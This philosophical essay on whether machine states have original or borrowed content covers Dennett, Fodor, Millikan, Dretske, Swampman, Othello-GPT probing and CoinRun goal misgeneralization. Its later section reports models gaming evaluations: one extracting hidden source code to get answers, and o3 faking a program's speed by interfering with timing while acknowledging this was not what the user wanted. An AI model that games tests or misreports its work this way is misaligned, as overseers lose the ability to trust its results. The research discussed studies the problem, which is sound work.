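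The argument therefore uses "artefact" in two senses. If an artefact is something that a mind made for a purpose, people are not artefacts. If it is anything with a history of design, including design without a designer, people are artefacts, but there is no longer much reason to accept the first premise. The examples that supported it were encyclopedias and vending machines, which could get their meaning from their makers' thoughts.

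Dennett anticipates part of this reply. He says that if any intentionality deserves to be called original, it is natural selection's, and he is pleased that the regress ends in something that represents nothing. He also argues that natural selection is enough like a mind to play this role because it favours things under some descriptions and not others, just as George IV wondered whether Scott was the author of *Waverley* but not whether Scott was Scott. For example, some of the enzymes that prepare amino acids for building proteins also discard a wrong one they have picked up. Such an enzyme has no idea that it is correcting an error, but it has this ability because what its predecessors discarded were errors.

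The enzyme example shows that evolution can favour something for one reason and not another, but not that evolution contains anything with a truth condition. In *Deconstructing Dennett Darwin*, Fodor (1996) accepted that selection depends on descriptions in this way, but argued that the intentionality of minds is quite different and does not reduce to it.

In his reply to Fodor, *Granny versus mother nature*, Dennett says that the beauty of Darwin's theory is that it explains how meaning can come from the meaningless by small steps, as life came gradually from the non-living. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that evolution could produce meaning only if it already had some. But it undermines the comparison with maps, because a map gets its meaning from people who already mean something. If our thoughts came about as Dennett says, their content does not come from any other content,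 and so it is original.

So the argument shows that a system can have original content even if it was designed to help something else survive, since otherwise people would not have it. It does not show that people have only borrowed content. Engineers built the robot to protect someone, but that is not enough to show that all its content is borrowed from them. Whether a state's content is borrowed depends on how the state got it. The red light gets its meaning from an engineer's decision, but the state about the water behind the dam does not.

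### What Searle would reject

Searle does not need to accept Dennett's first premise, because it is stronger than anything Searle argued for. He allowed that an artefact with the right causal powers could think. For Searle, what matters is what a brain can do now. Its thoughts would be intrinsically about things whether natural selection produced it or an engineer copied it from a brain that natural selection produced.

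This blocks the argument, because where people came from no longer affects whether their content is intrinsic. But Searle then has to explain what the robot lacks. He can't point to the fact that people made it, so he has to appeal to the brain's causal powers, which he never specified.

### Granny's zinnias

Fodor agrees with the first premise and attacks the second. In an exchange reproduced in Leiter Reports' *Fodor v. Dennett on Adaptationism* (2007), he complains that Darwin made too much of the analogy between artificial selection, where someone selects, and natural selection, where no one does. An architect can design arches and get the spaces between them as a by-product. Fodor asks how a design can differ from its by-products when there is no architect.

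In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor gives the example of Granny, who breeds zinnias to sell at the market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots, so she always ends up choosing plants with such roots, but she is selecting for price. If buyers started to prefer plants with short roots, she would breed those. She selects for whatever she has in mind when she makes her choice.

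In a pond where nearly all the small black things in the air are flies, frogs that snap at flies and frogs that snap at small black things eat equally well. The claim that evolution selected frogs for catching flies is a claim about what would have happened if most of the black things had been pellets. Fodor sees two ways there could be a fact about this. Natural selection could have something in mind, as Granny does, but it has no mind. Or there could be general laws about which traits win, but Fodor doubts that there are any, because whether it helps to be big, green, or fast depends on the rest of the animal and its surroundings. He concludes that natural selection cannot distinguish what it selects for from what merely comes along with it.

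If Fodor is right, Dennett's parallel between people and robots fails, because the robot has functions and natural selection gives people none. Millikan's and Papineau's theories would fail too.

But Fodor also considers a case that suggests a third possibility. The philosopher Elliott Sober imagined a sieve with round holes and a batch of pebbles in which all the round ones, and only those, are red. Only red pebbles fall through, yet the sieve sorts them by shape. Fodor admits that the sieve's structure is enough to settle this, without a mind or a general law of selection, since a green round pebble would also have fallen through. He sets the case aside because competition is essential to Darwinian selection and plays no part in the sieve.

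This reason does not seem good enough. A frog's gut has a structure too, and it gets no nutrition from a pellet. If most of the black things had been pellets, frogs that snapped at all of them would have gone hungry, whatever their competitors were doing. So evolution can select frogs for catching food rather than for catching black things, without having either in mind.

*On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution* makes the related point that selection by breeders is a special case of ordinary evolution. A breeder's tastes help decide which dogs reproduce, just as a predator's tastes help decide which of its prey do. On this view, Granny's preferences are part of the environment in which her zinnias live or die. Because she has a mind, we can ask her what she selects for, which makes it easier to say, but selection doesn't require a mind.

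### No deeper fact

Dennett also concludes that there is sometimes no further fact about what a state means, whether or not our content is borrowed. What a state means depends on its function, and when more than one account of a thing's function is well supported, Dennett thinks there is no further fact about which is right. We can usually ask a machine's designers what it is for, but we cannot ask natural selection what hearts or brain states are for. Looking into our own minds does not help, because a person's states could change their meaning as the two-bitser's did, without the person noticing.

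Dennett's most useful example comes from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. Many animals, from fish to human beings, have nerve circuits that are very sensitive to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. Before there were churches and bridges, almost nothing produced such a pattern except another animal facing the viewer. When the circuit responds, a fish turns towards the pattern and gets ready to flee.

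The fish's state might mean *vertical symmetry*, *something is looking at me* or *predator*. On the first reading, the fish is right whenever the pattern is there. Dennett prefers something like the second, because it explains why so many animals have the circuit. On that reading the state is sometimes false, but a quick warning is worth a few false alarms. He does not think anything beyond this kind of reasoning makes the second reading correct.

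Dennett also says that designers' intentions do not settle the matter. Someone might sincerely try to make a pocket watch and produce one that is useless as a watch but superb as a paperweight. The franchise holder in Panama may have been a fool, so his choice of the two-bitser is one more event that needs interpreting. This is hard to reconcile with Dennett's earlier claim that the franchise holder's choice decided whether the first quarter-balboa was a mistake. If that choice settles nothing, it is unclear why the machine he selected should differ from one that arrived by accident.

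John McCarthy, an AI pioneer whom Searle had criticised for talking of thermostats as having beliefs, agreed with Dennett against Searle but thought Dennett exaggerated how often rival interpretations arise. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) compared the problem to breaking a code. A coded message could in principle have two quite different solutions, but Claude Shannon had shown that this is extremely improbable when the key is much shorter than the message. McCarthy gave an exception, a French sentence saying that the prisoner is dead and told them nothing. In a simple substitution code, the letter that stands for the "m" of *mort* (dead) appears only once, so it could equally stand for "f", making the prisoner *fort* (strong). The rest of the message has only one solution. McCarthy expected that any reasonably elaborate robot would also have only one interpretation.

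This is a good reason to think that complexity removes many ambiguities. The robot's state about the dam has to fit with its states about rivers, power and other robots, whereas a coin tester has only one task. But a codebreaker already knows what French sentences mean and needs only to find the right one. The robot's states would also fit together equally well on a twin planet where something other than water flowed through the dam, so this fit cannot settle every question like Jones's.

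### Millikan's disagreement with Dennett

In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan agrees with Dennett that natural selection is the ultimate source of human purposes, but she does not think this makes their content a matter of interpretation.

Dennett distinguishes between ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its design is for. For example, we can expect a smoke alarm to sound when there is smoke without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as rational and work out what it would do, given what it ought to believe and want. Millikan takes Dennett to hold that the intentional stance is more basic, because we rely on it even to interpret nature's designs, but she thinks the design stance is more basic.

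She begins by asking why we expect someone who has acted sensibly so far to go on doing so. Suppose you can see only a corner of a sheet of paper, and the marks on it look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the paper to match the rest of Stockholm only if you thought the marks had come from a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions are evidence of more to come only if something has shaped the creature to act sensibly. Treating a creature as rational therefore assumes that it has a certain kind of history, and that history is not up to the interpreter.

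Dennett also draws on Quine's argument that translation is always indeterminate. That argument assumes that the meaning of each word or belief depends on its connections with many others, so an interpreter could change many of them together and still fit all the evidence. Millikan replies that even if this is true of human thought, it can't apply to natural selection, which has no beliefs and draws no inferences. Evidence about which traits spread, and why, may be poor, but that doesn't make the past indefinite. She also notes that Dennett wavers between saying that there may be no deeper facts about meaning and saying that there are none.

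Millikan accepts that some functions are imprecise. The peacock's tail seems to be a compromise between flying and attracting mates. If a sensory state had served two purposes that needed slightly different information, its content could be divided between them. She thinks the frog's state does not mean *dark speck*, because a catch did not keep frogs alive by being a dark speck. But it is vague whether the state means *fly*, *frog food* or something about protein, since there is no principled way to decide how abstractly to describe what helped earlier frogs.

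Thoughts can also lose their definite content in conditions our abilities did not evolve for. A stereoscope shows each eye a different picture, and the viewer sees one object that belongs to neither picture in particular. A man who has confused identical twins for years has one thought about two people. But the loss is local, so his confusion about the twins does not make it unclear what he thinks about his sister.

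On this approach, Jones's first thought on seeing a schmorse is probably a false thought about a horse, because his ability to recognise horses came from meeting horses. If he stayed on Twin Earth for thirty years and learned to ride, his thought might come to be about both animals, like the thought about the twins. There would then be no single answer to whether he was right, although there was one on the day he arrived.

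The disagreement between Millikan and Dennett depends partly on what Dennett means by a "well supported" interpretation. If he means support from the evidence people happen to have, he is wrong, since burning a diary does not change what happened to its author. If he means support from all the facts, including ones nobody will ever discover, Millikan can agree that there is no answer when those facts support two interpretations equally. They would then disagree mainly about how often such ties occur. The frog's state may be tied between *food* and *protein*, but the frog is wrong about the pellet on either interpretation.

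## Othello-GPT: inner states to which no designer assigned a meaning

The survival robot's state about the water behind its dam did not seem to borrow its content from the sleeper, but the robot is imaginary. Researchers have found states in real machines that also raise the question of whether their content is borrowed. One of the most closely studied of these machines is a neural network that predicts moves in the board game Othello.

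In Othello, one player has black discs and the other white, and they take turns placing them on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can therefore change squares that are not next to the new disc.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million computer-generated Othello games, with each move chosen at random from the legal ones. The network has the same general design as the language models behind chatbots, but its training data contained only lists of moves, such as "F4, F3", without the rules or any picture of the board.

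### How training works

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers by long chains of addition and multiplication by fixed numbers called weights. Othello-GPT has 25 million weights, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Each move enters the network as a list of 512 numbers. Eight layers of arithmetic transform the list in turn, mixing in numbers from the lists for earlier moves. The numbers that come out of each layer are called activations. The network uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc.

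After training, the weights stay the same, but the activations differ for every sequence of moves. The weights are therefore like the connections in the jay's brain, and the activations are like its state C.

Training starts from random weights. A program takes the beginning of a recorded game, has the network predict the next move, and calculates the prediction error from p, the probability that the network gave to the move in the record:

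E = −ln p

Suppose that a game opens F4, F3, and that after F4 the network gives F3 a probability of 0.02. The error is then 3.9. For each weight, calculus gives the slope of the error, which is how fast the error would rise if that weight alone grew slightly. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After the step, the network might give F3 a probability of 0.03, which lowers the error to 3.5. The program repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over millions of games.

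White has three legal replies to F4. Since the computer chose moves at random, the best possible prediction gives each reply a probability of one third, which gives an error of 1.1. To get the error that low, the network has to separate legal moves from illegal ones, although the formula for the error has no term for the board.

After training, the move the network rated most probable was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before. Memorising games does not explain this, because Li and colleagues also trained a network without any games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

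### Finding a board in the activations

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a crow that hears two people call out their Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves too. The players discover that the crow has laid out two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches their board. They would naturally conclude that the crow relies on the seeds. They could be more confident if they moved a seed and the crow's next call changed to match.

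Li and colleagues used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small separate program that learns to guess, from the network's activations alone, whether a square is empty or holds a black or a white disc. Their best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe misclassified 26% when used on a network with random weights.

An accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. So the researchers edited the activations partway through the network's calculation. They might, for example, change them until the probe classified the disc on E6 as black, where the moves had left a white one. They then let the calculation continue and counted two kinds of mistake: predicted moves that were illegal on the altered board, and legal moves that the network failed to predict. Over 1,000 positions, the average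 was 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the edits. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could have reached the altered board, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

The later layers respond to the activations by a rule that also covers boards no game could reach, just as the rule for bee dances covers directions in which no bee has flown. On Millikan's theory, the edited state is false in the way a misled forager's dance is false. The later layers use it as they always do, just as worker bees fly where the dance sends them, and the model outputs a move that is illegal in the real game.

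### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues had looked for black and white discs because people describe the board that way. They needed a fairly complex probe to find them, because simpler linear probes, which only add up the activations in fixed proportions, got at least a fifth of the squares wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting worry that the probe, rather than the network, had computed the state of the board.

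Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry by training linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. In the best layer these probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, while linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75%. The researchers could also edit the model's board more simply, turning one of "your" discs into one of "mine" by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations in each layer. Judged against the edited board, the model's predictions then contained 0.10 mistakes per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

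*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how much of the board one could predict using only facts such as who played on a square and how long ago, without working out colour changes. It concluded that the evidence for a model of the board is strongest in the "mine" and "yours" code.

The states are better read as "mine" and "yours" than as "black" and "white" because of how the later layers use them. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players when it is stated in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's, so the network needs only one version of it. Correlation alone does not favour this reading, because once we know whose turn it is, a state that correlates with "mine" also correlates with "black" or "white".

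### How much of the board

Later studies disagree about how good the network's model of the board is. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games. They could map one model's activations closely onto another's, and they consider this much stronger evidence than the probes provide. It suggests that the representation of the board is not a quirk of one network. But similar activations do not show that any of the networks uses them, so the edits remain the best evidence on that point.

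Vafa, Chang and colleagues were more sceptical in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks further on a few labelled games, and looked at how they labelled other games. A network that relied on the board should treat two sequences of moves alike if they lead to the same position, and differently if they do not. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network of Othello-GPT's type scored 0.70 for treating the same positions alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A network with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.84.

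The trained networks tended to confuse positions that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained another type of network to output the whole board, it often produced a board with some squares wrong but the right legal moves. They concluded that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal.

This is a good reason not to say that the network has a model of the board that it can use for any purpose, but a weaker reason to deny that its states have content. The jay's state C may guide nothing except turning away from insects, and it could still be false when the insect is harmless.

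### Dretske's recruitment test

For a state to acquire a natural indicator function, as the jay's did, Dretske's account requires four things. Applied to the network, they are:

1. The activations indicate what is on the board.
2. They cause the network's predictions.
3. They came to cause those predictions because they indicated what is on the board.
4. Nobody gave them this job.

On Dretske's strict definition, the activations do not quite indicate the board, because indication requires a perfect correlation and the probes are 99.6% accurate. Nanda and colleagues also found that their probes became less accurate towards the end of the game. If a weaker correlation is enough, the activations clearly indicate the board, but Dretske must then also appeal to how the state is used, as he did with the jay that lived among harmless mimics.

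The edits show that the activations cause the predictions, but late in the game the network may have more than one way to reach them. From about the thirtieth move, the legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board does. Each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up, so there may be an easier way to find the legal ones. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, though, with 0.112 mistakes per position compared with 1.988 without them.

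It is harder to show that training connected the activations to the predictions because of what the activations indicated. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, provide the best evidence. They trained a network on Othello, then repeated the training run exactly and split each change to the weights into three parts. The first part came from an activation's effect on the next prediction, the second from its effect on later predictions, and the third from calculations that used the same weights but did not involve that activation. They measured how far each part had moved the activation towards its final form.

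For squares that affect which moves are legal next, the immediate effect on prediction helped shape the activations. For the other squares, this influence was indistinguishable from zero, but the network still learned them, though less reliably, through the two indirect influences. So training seems to have shaped the activations for a square because they carried information about that square that the network needed, sometimes for a later move.

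The comparison with the jay is imperfect. The jay's state already correlated with monarchs before learning gave it any effect on behaviour, whereas training had to build most of the network's representation of the board together with its use of that representation. But each small change to the weights depended on how useful the activations already were, so what they indicated could still explain why the later layers came to rely on them. Training recruited the activations gradually and shaped them as it did so.

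The engineers chose the game, the formula for the error and the number of layers, but they didn't choose what any activation would indicate. Li and colleagues expected a different code from the one that Nanda and colleagues found. Their expectation didn't determine what the state indicated, and they could be wrong about it, like the psychologist who thinks that her rat is responding to the light.

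### Indicating the board or lowering the error

One could accept all this and still say that the activations' only function is to lower the prediction error. Training measures nothing else, and it would have favoured any activations that lowered the error as much, whatever they indicated. On this view, the board is the researchers' description of activations that merely help with prediction.

But everything that training favours is for lowering the error, just as everything that natural selection favours helps with survival and reproduction. We call pumping blood the heart's function and responding to light the eye's function because that is what each contributes. The activations for E6 lower the error by letting the later layers take account of the disc on E6. These activations can have both functions, just as the bee's dance is for sending workers southeast and also for bringing in nectar.

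The activations indicate more than which moves are legal. If they indicated only that, the researchers could not have changed the owner of one disc in the activations and obtained the right new set of moves, on boards that no game could reach. The legal-moves reading is still a stronger rival, because indicating only legal moves would lower the error just as well, and it fits the finding that the networks confuse positions with the same next moves.

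Li and colleagues also measured how much each square contributed to a prediction. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the predicted move legal. In a second network, trained on expert games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about good moves. The function of the activations therefore seems to depend on what helped in training. In the first network, the activations for a square probably have the function of indicating whose disc is there when this affects a present or future move. If they are wrong about a square that will never matter again, it is unclear whether they have malfunctioned.

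People's conventions still play some part in the content. If the board is turned by 180 degrees, C5 and F4 change places, but the starting position and the rules stay the same, so the lists of moves describe games on the turned board equally well. The activations that go with a disc on C5 also go with a disc on F4 of the turned board, and nothing inside the network determines which of the two squares they represent. That depends on the notation people use for the squares, which *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts among the principles that connect the network with the game. So the network may borrow from people the link between its inputs and particular squares, but it does not borrow the distinction between "mine" and "yours", which the notation does not contain.

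### Four networks with the same weights

Millikan and Dretske think that content depends on history, so on their view two identical networks could differ in content. Suppose four networks have exactly the same weights as Othello-GPT. Gradient descent produced the weights of the first, and someone copied the second from the first. An engineer who knew the rules of Othello wrote the third by hand and decided what each activation would stand for. The builders of the fourth drew 25 million random weights as a starting point for training, happened to draw these, and never trained the network. All four make the same predictions, including the same rare mistakes.

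| How the weights came about | Millikan | Dretske | Searle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Content of its own, from derived functions | Content of its own, from natural functions | Only what people lend it |
| Copying | Content of its own, from functions it inherited | Unclear, because this network has learned nothing itself | Only what people lend it |
| An engineer's design | Content borrowed from the engineer | Content borrowed from the engineer | Only what people lend it |
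| Chance | No content | No content | Only what people lend it |

The table shows what their theories imply, since none of them discussed this case.

For Millikan, the trained network is like the otter pup, with the lists of moves in place of the mother's diet. Derived functions need a producer with a relational function, but the product need not have had rivals. Her view therefore allows for the fact that gradient descent doesn't test rival networks against one another, as natural selection tests rival animals. The copy would also meet her conditions, since it exists partly because of what the original's activations did.

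Dretske has more trouble with the copy, which has never learned anything, because he held that a new machine cannot have original intentionality. Nanda and colleagues used weights that Li and colleagues had supplied, so the network in which they found "mine" and "yours" was itself a copy. A computer also copies a network's weights from storage into working memory each time somebody runs it, so if copying removed the content, trained networks would lose it almost as soon as training ended. Dretske could say that copying the weights moves the same network to another place, or he could accept that copies inherit functions, as frogs inherit instincts, and give up his claim about new machines. The second answer seems better, because two copies can run at once and people can train them in different directions.

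For Searle, none of the four networks has content of its own, because they all run the same program and he denies that running a program is sufficient for content. People may lend content to the predictions of all four by using them, and the engineer may lend some to the activations of the third. But Searle treats the networks alike because they have the same powers now, and by that reasoning a duplicate of a person would have content of its own.

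### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact physical double of himself. Like Millikan's accidental double, this Swampman would walk, talk and greet Davidson's friends. Davidson accepted that it would have no thoughts. Searle would presumably disagree, because Swampman's brain would have the same causal powers as Davidson's.

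Many philosophers also find it obvious that Swampman could think, and regard this as an objection to theories based on history. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, illustrates the usual reply with a man who has a heart attack at the moment his double appears. Something is wrong with the man, because his heart is for pumping blood. But the double's organs are not for anything, so there is no more reason to say that its heart is failing than to say that the rest of its body is unsuited to such a heart. Similarly, when the trained network's activations misrepresent who owns the disc on E6, something has gone wrong by the standard of the training that shaped it. When the chance network's activations fail to match the board, nothing has gone wrong, because they were never supposed to match it.

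*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, summarises David Papineau's reply, which resembles Millikan's comparison with theories of what water is. Imagining another liquid that behaves exactly like water doesn't show that water is not H2O, and in the same way, imagining a man made by lightning doesn't refute a theory about the thoughts of real people. The reply is fair, and it also covers the chance network, since nobody will ever draw 25 million weights by luck. It doesn't cover the copied network, because that network is real.

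The forum post suggests that one could drop the appeal to history and ask only whether a thing has the structure that selection or learning would normally produce. Swampman and the chance network would then have content from the start, but so would "1+1=2" if drifting gas particles happened to form it. One could rule out the gas by also requiring that something use the pattern, as the later layers use the activations. But without history, it is harder to say when whatever uses the pattern is making a mistake.

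Lalor thinks that Swampman starts without content but acquires it very quickly. Suppose a fly buzzes around Swampman as he appears, and he waves at it and follows it with his eyes. Lalor argues that the states controlling his behaviour are now about the fly, because he has made contact with a particular environment. The forum post similarly suggests that Swampman's brain would soon adjust his thoughts to fit his surroundings. The post's suggestion works for Swampman because his brain changes with experience. The chance network's weights would stay the same through a thousand games, so it could not acquire content in that way without further training.

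People are also much less sure that the chance network has content than that Swampman does. This may be because they imagine Swampman as conscious and find it hard to believe that he could feel pain yet think about nothing. If so, the intuition about Swampman is mainly evidence about consciousness, and it doesn't show that history is irrelevant to what a network's activations represent.

The chance network could still acquire a history. Suppose its builders find that it already predicts legal moves and keep it for that reason, after throwing away a thousand other random networks. Lalor considers a similar case in which swampmen survive and have children because their inner states happen to match their surroundings. He argues that this would be real natural selection, even though it favours all their abilities at once, and that the children would have contentful states. The builders likewise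 keep the whole network at once, and they know nothing about its activations. But the network predicts legal moves only because those activations match the board, so the match helps explain why they kept it.

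## A game agent that learned the wrong goal: when training departs from the designer's purpose

Othello-GPT's engineers wanted it to predict the next move well, and training favoured whatever improved its predictions, so nobody had to choose between the engineers' purpose and the effect of training. The two differ in some other systems, and one of the clearest examples is a program that learned to play a video game by reinforcement learning.

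In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes its situation, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and then observes its new situation. The training procedure adjusts the agent's weights to make actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected and less likely if they led to less, without ever showing the agent the correct action. It can also credit an action for a reward that arrives many steps later, as when a good opening move in chess gets credit for a win. Engineers often freeze the weights when training ends, so the agent keeps the behavior it learned even if it no longer receives any reward.

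### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a game called CoinRun. A small figure starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, too many for it to succeed by memorising a few routes. In every level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

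In the test, the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal. The reward was always for getting the coin, as they intended. Let R be the rule that rewards touching the coin and R′ a rule that rewards reaching the right-hand end. R and R′ reward exactly the same runs on the training levels, but they differ on the test levels, where the agent does well by R′ and badly by R.

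Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a policy that only moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, because coins often lie in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava, and they show it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues, who measured chance differently, also found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so the coin may have had some influence.

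Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent run past it much less often in the test, and higher percentages helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that an agent could cope with coins anywhere in the level after training on coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth.

Even "the end of the level" may be the wrong description of what the agent pursued. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. Their network also included a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and which training uses to judge each action. The critic's estimate was highest next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. So the agent's actions were directed at moving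 right, the critic's estimates were tied to the wall, and neither tracked the coin.

### Models that pursue the score

A different failure occurred in a much larger system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested it on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR considered neither estimate reliable. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR states that it did not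 change its conclusions as a result.

Misunderstanding the task does not explain every case in which a model cheats. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to run almost instantly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. The model received no reward for its scores in these evaluations, so METR treats the cheating as evidence of what earlier training had taught it.

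*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) offers some support for this. It compares two DeepSeek models with the same design and pretraining. The one later trained mainly by reinforcement learning exploited shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, and the one later trained mainly on examples did so in 0.6%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the gap.

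In CoinRun, the reward matched what the designers wanted, but the agent's behaviour matched neither. In the coding tasks, training most likely rewarded cheating sometimes, so the behaviour matched the reward but not what the developers wanted.

### What the agent's state is for

Suppose an inner state, G, keeps the CoinRun agent heading right. Langosco and colleagues studied the agent's behaviour and the critic's estimates, but unlike the researchers who worked on Othello-GPT, they did not search the network for such a state. Millikan and Dretske did not discuss this case, but their theories apply to it.

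G might be for getting coins because the designers wanted a coin collector. Millikan's account of made-to-order tools supports this for the agent as a whole, since the agent came about in roughly the way designers usually get what they intend. It would then have a function that it performs badly, like the crooked clamp. But Langosco and colleagues also built the test to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal, so they had reason to be pleased when it ran past the coin, as the trade school is pleased when its soft screwdriver slips. Whatever they intended, they intended it only for the agent, because they had no thoughts about G.

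A second team could run exactly the same training program, down to the random numbers, because it wants an agent that runs to the right. For this team, the coin only marks the end of a level. The two agents would be identical, with identical training, but if designers' intentions fixed the content of G, it would mean *coin* in one and *end* in the other. Such a difference is reasonable for the vending machine in Panama, since its owner put its state to use, but much less plausible for a state that neither team knew about.

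G's content might instead depend on what training rewarded. This seems to produce a tie, because every rewarded run reached both the coin and the end of the level. Armstrong and colleagues built a system that illustrates the tie. After training, it generated two candidate rules for the reward, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end, and a person had to choose between them by looking at pictures. The system then went on training with the chosen rule and got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. (Armstrong and one of his four co-authors worked at the company Aligned AI, and the method is proprietary.)

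But the history of training also includes the program that gave the rewards, and this program checked whether the agent had touched the coin. If the coin had been elsewhere, running to the end would have earned nothing, and the experiment with 2% of levels shows that training would then have produced a different agent. The same kind of fact separated food from pellets in the frog's case, since a frog's gut gets nothing from a pellet. This fact also favours *coin* on Dretske's account of recruitment, since training connected G with moving right only because moving right led to coins. On this reading, G represents the coin as lying to the right, which was true throughout training and is often false in the test.

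In the training levels, the coin and the end of the level both always lay to the right when G occurred, so Dretske's notion of indication does not by itself settle whether G means *coin* or *end*. The reason training recruited G favours *coin*.

On this reading, the designers' intentions and the training history both give the content *coin* in CoinRun, though the training history does so regardless of what anyone wanted. They give different results for the coding tasks. Developers want programs that work, but if training rewarded any program that passed the tests, the model's states acquired the function of getting programs to pass the tests.

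On Millikan's theory, the coin's position at the end of the level was a Normal condition for G's success, as air is for hearing. So when the coin is elsewhere, G fails without malfunctioning, like a healthy ear in a vacuum. The theory also raises a doubt about whether G has content. The bee's dance does not represent oxygen, because dances do not vary with it. If G stays on throughout every level, it does not vary with the coin or the wall either, so it may have a function but no content, like the clamp. States that respond to monsters are better candidates for content, because the agent needs them to differ from moment to moment. The doubt about G fits the good results of moving right at random, since that policy represents neither coins nor walls.

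Dennett would probably say that no fact decides between the two descriptions of G when both are well supported. CoinRun supports this view less than one might expect, because the researchers have the training program and can find out what it would have produced under other conditions. But these facts show that G has several functions without settling which one to call the agent's goal. G moved the agent right, which took it to the end of the level, and so to the coin and the reward. On Millikan's theory, each of these effects is one of G's functions, as with the bee's dance.

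The same difficulty arises for people. Langosco and colleagues point out that evolution favoured people who left descendants, but people tend to care more about things like food and love. We don't conclude from this that hunger is a desire for descendants. By the same reasoning, the agent's goal could be to move right even though G is also for getting coins. Dennett is at least right that the agent need not have one goal that explains everything it does, since the critic favoured a different place from the one the agent ran to.

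Doubts about the goals of language models are often doubts about the evidence. A researcher who examined o3's reasoning writes, in *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, that the correct interpretation of the model is "we can't tell what it is", which leaves open whether there is a fact to find. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains why observation alone would not easily settle the question. A model that seeks the approval of whatever grades it behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended objective, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Apollo trains the model further on invented documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards, which is comparable to moving the coin.

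### Butlin on functions and goals

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that learning can create standards of success much as natural selection does. Training keeps combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes those that do not. A feature that persists because of some effect therefore has the function of producing that effect. This requires a system whose features can persist or change, and an environment that supplies its inputs, responds to its outputs and returns feedback that determines which features stay. Natural selection fits the same pattern, with a population of organisms in place of the network.

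A thing can have a function without having goals, as a heart does. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Some of its inner patterns correlate with pictures of pandas, and training makes these patterns cause the answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions for action, and Butlin takes this to show that the conditions are too weak. AlexNet classifies images without pursuing a goal, since its answers don't affect which image comes next and the feedback simply gives the correct answer.

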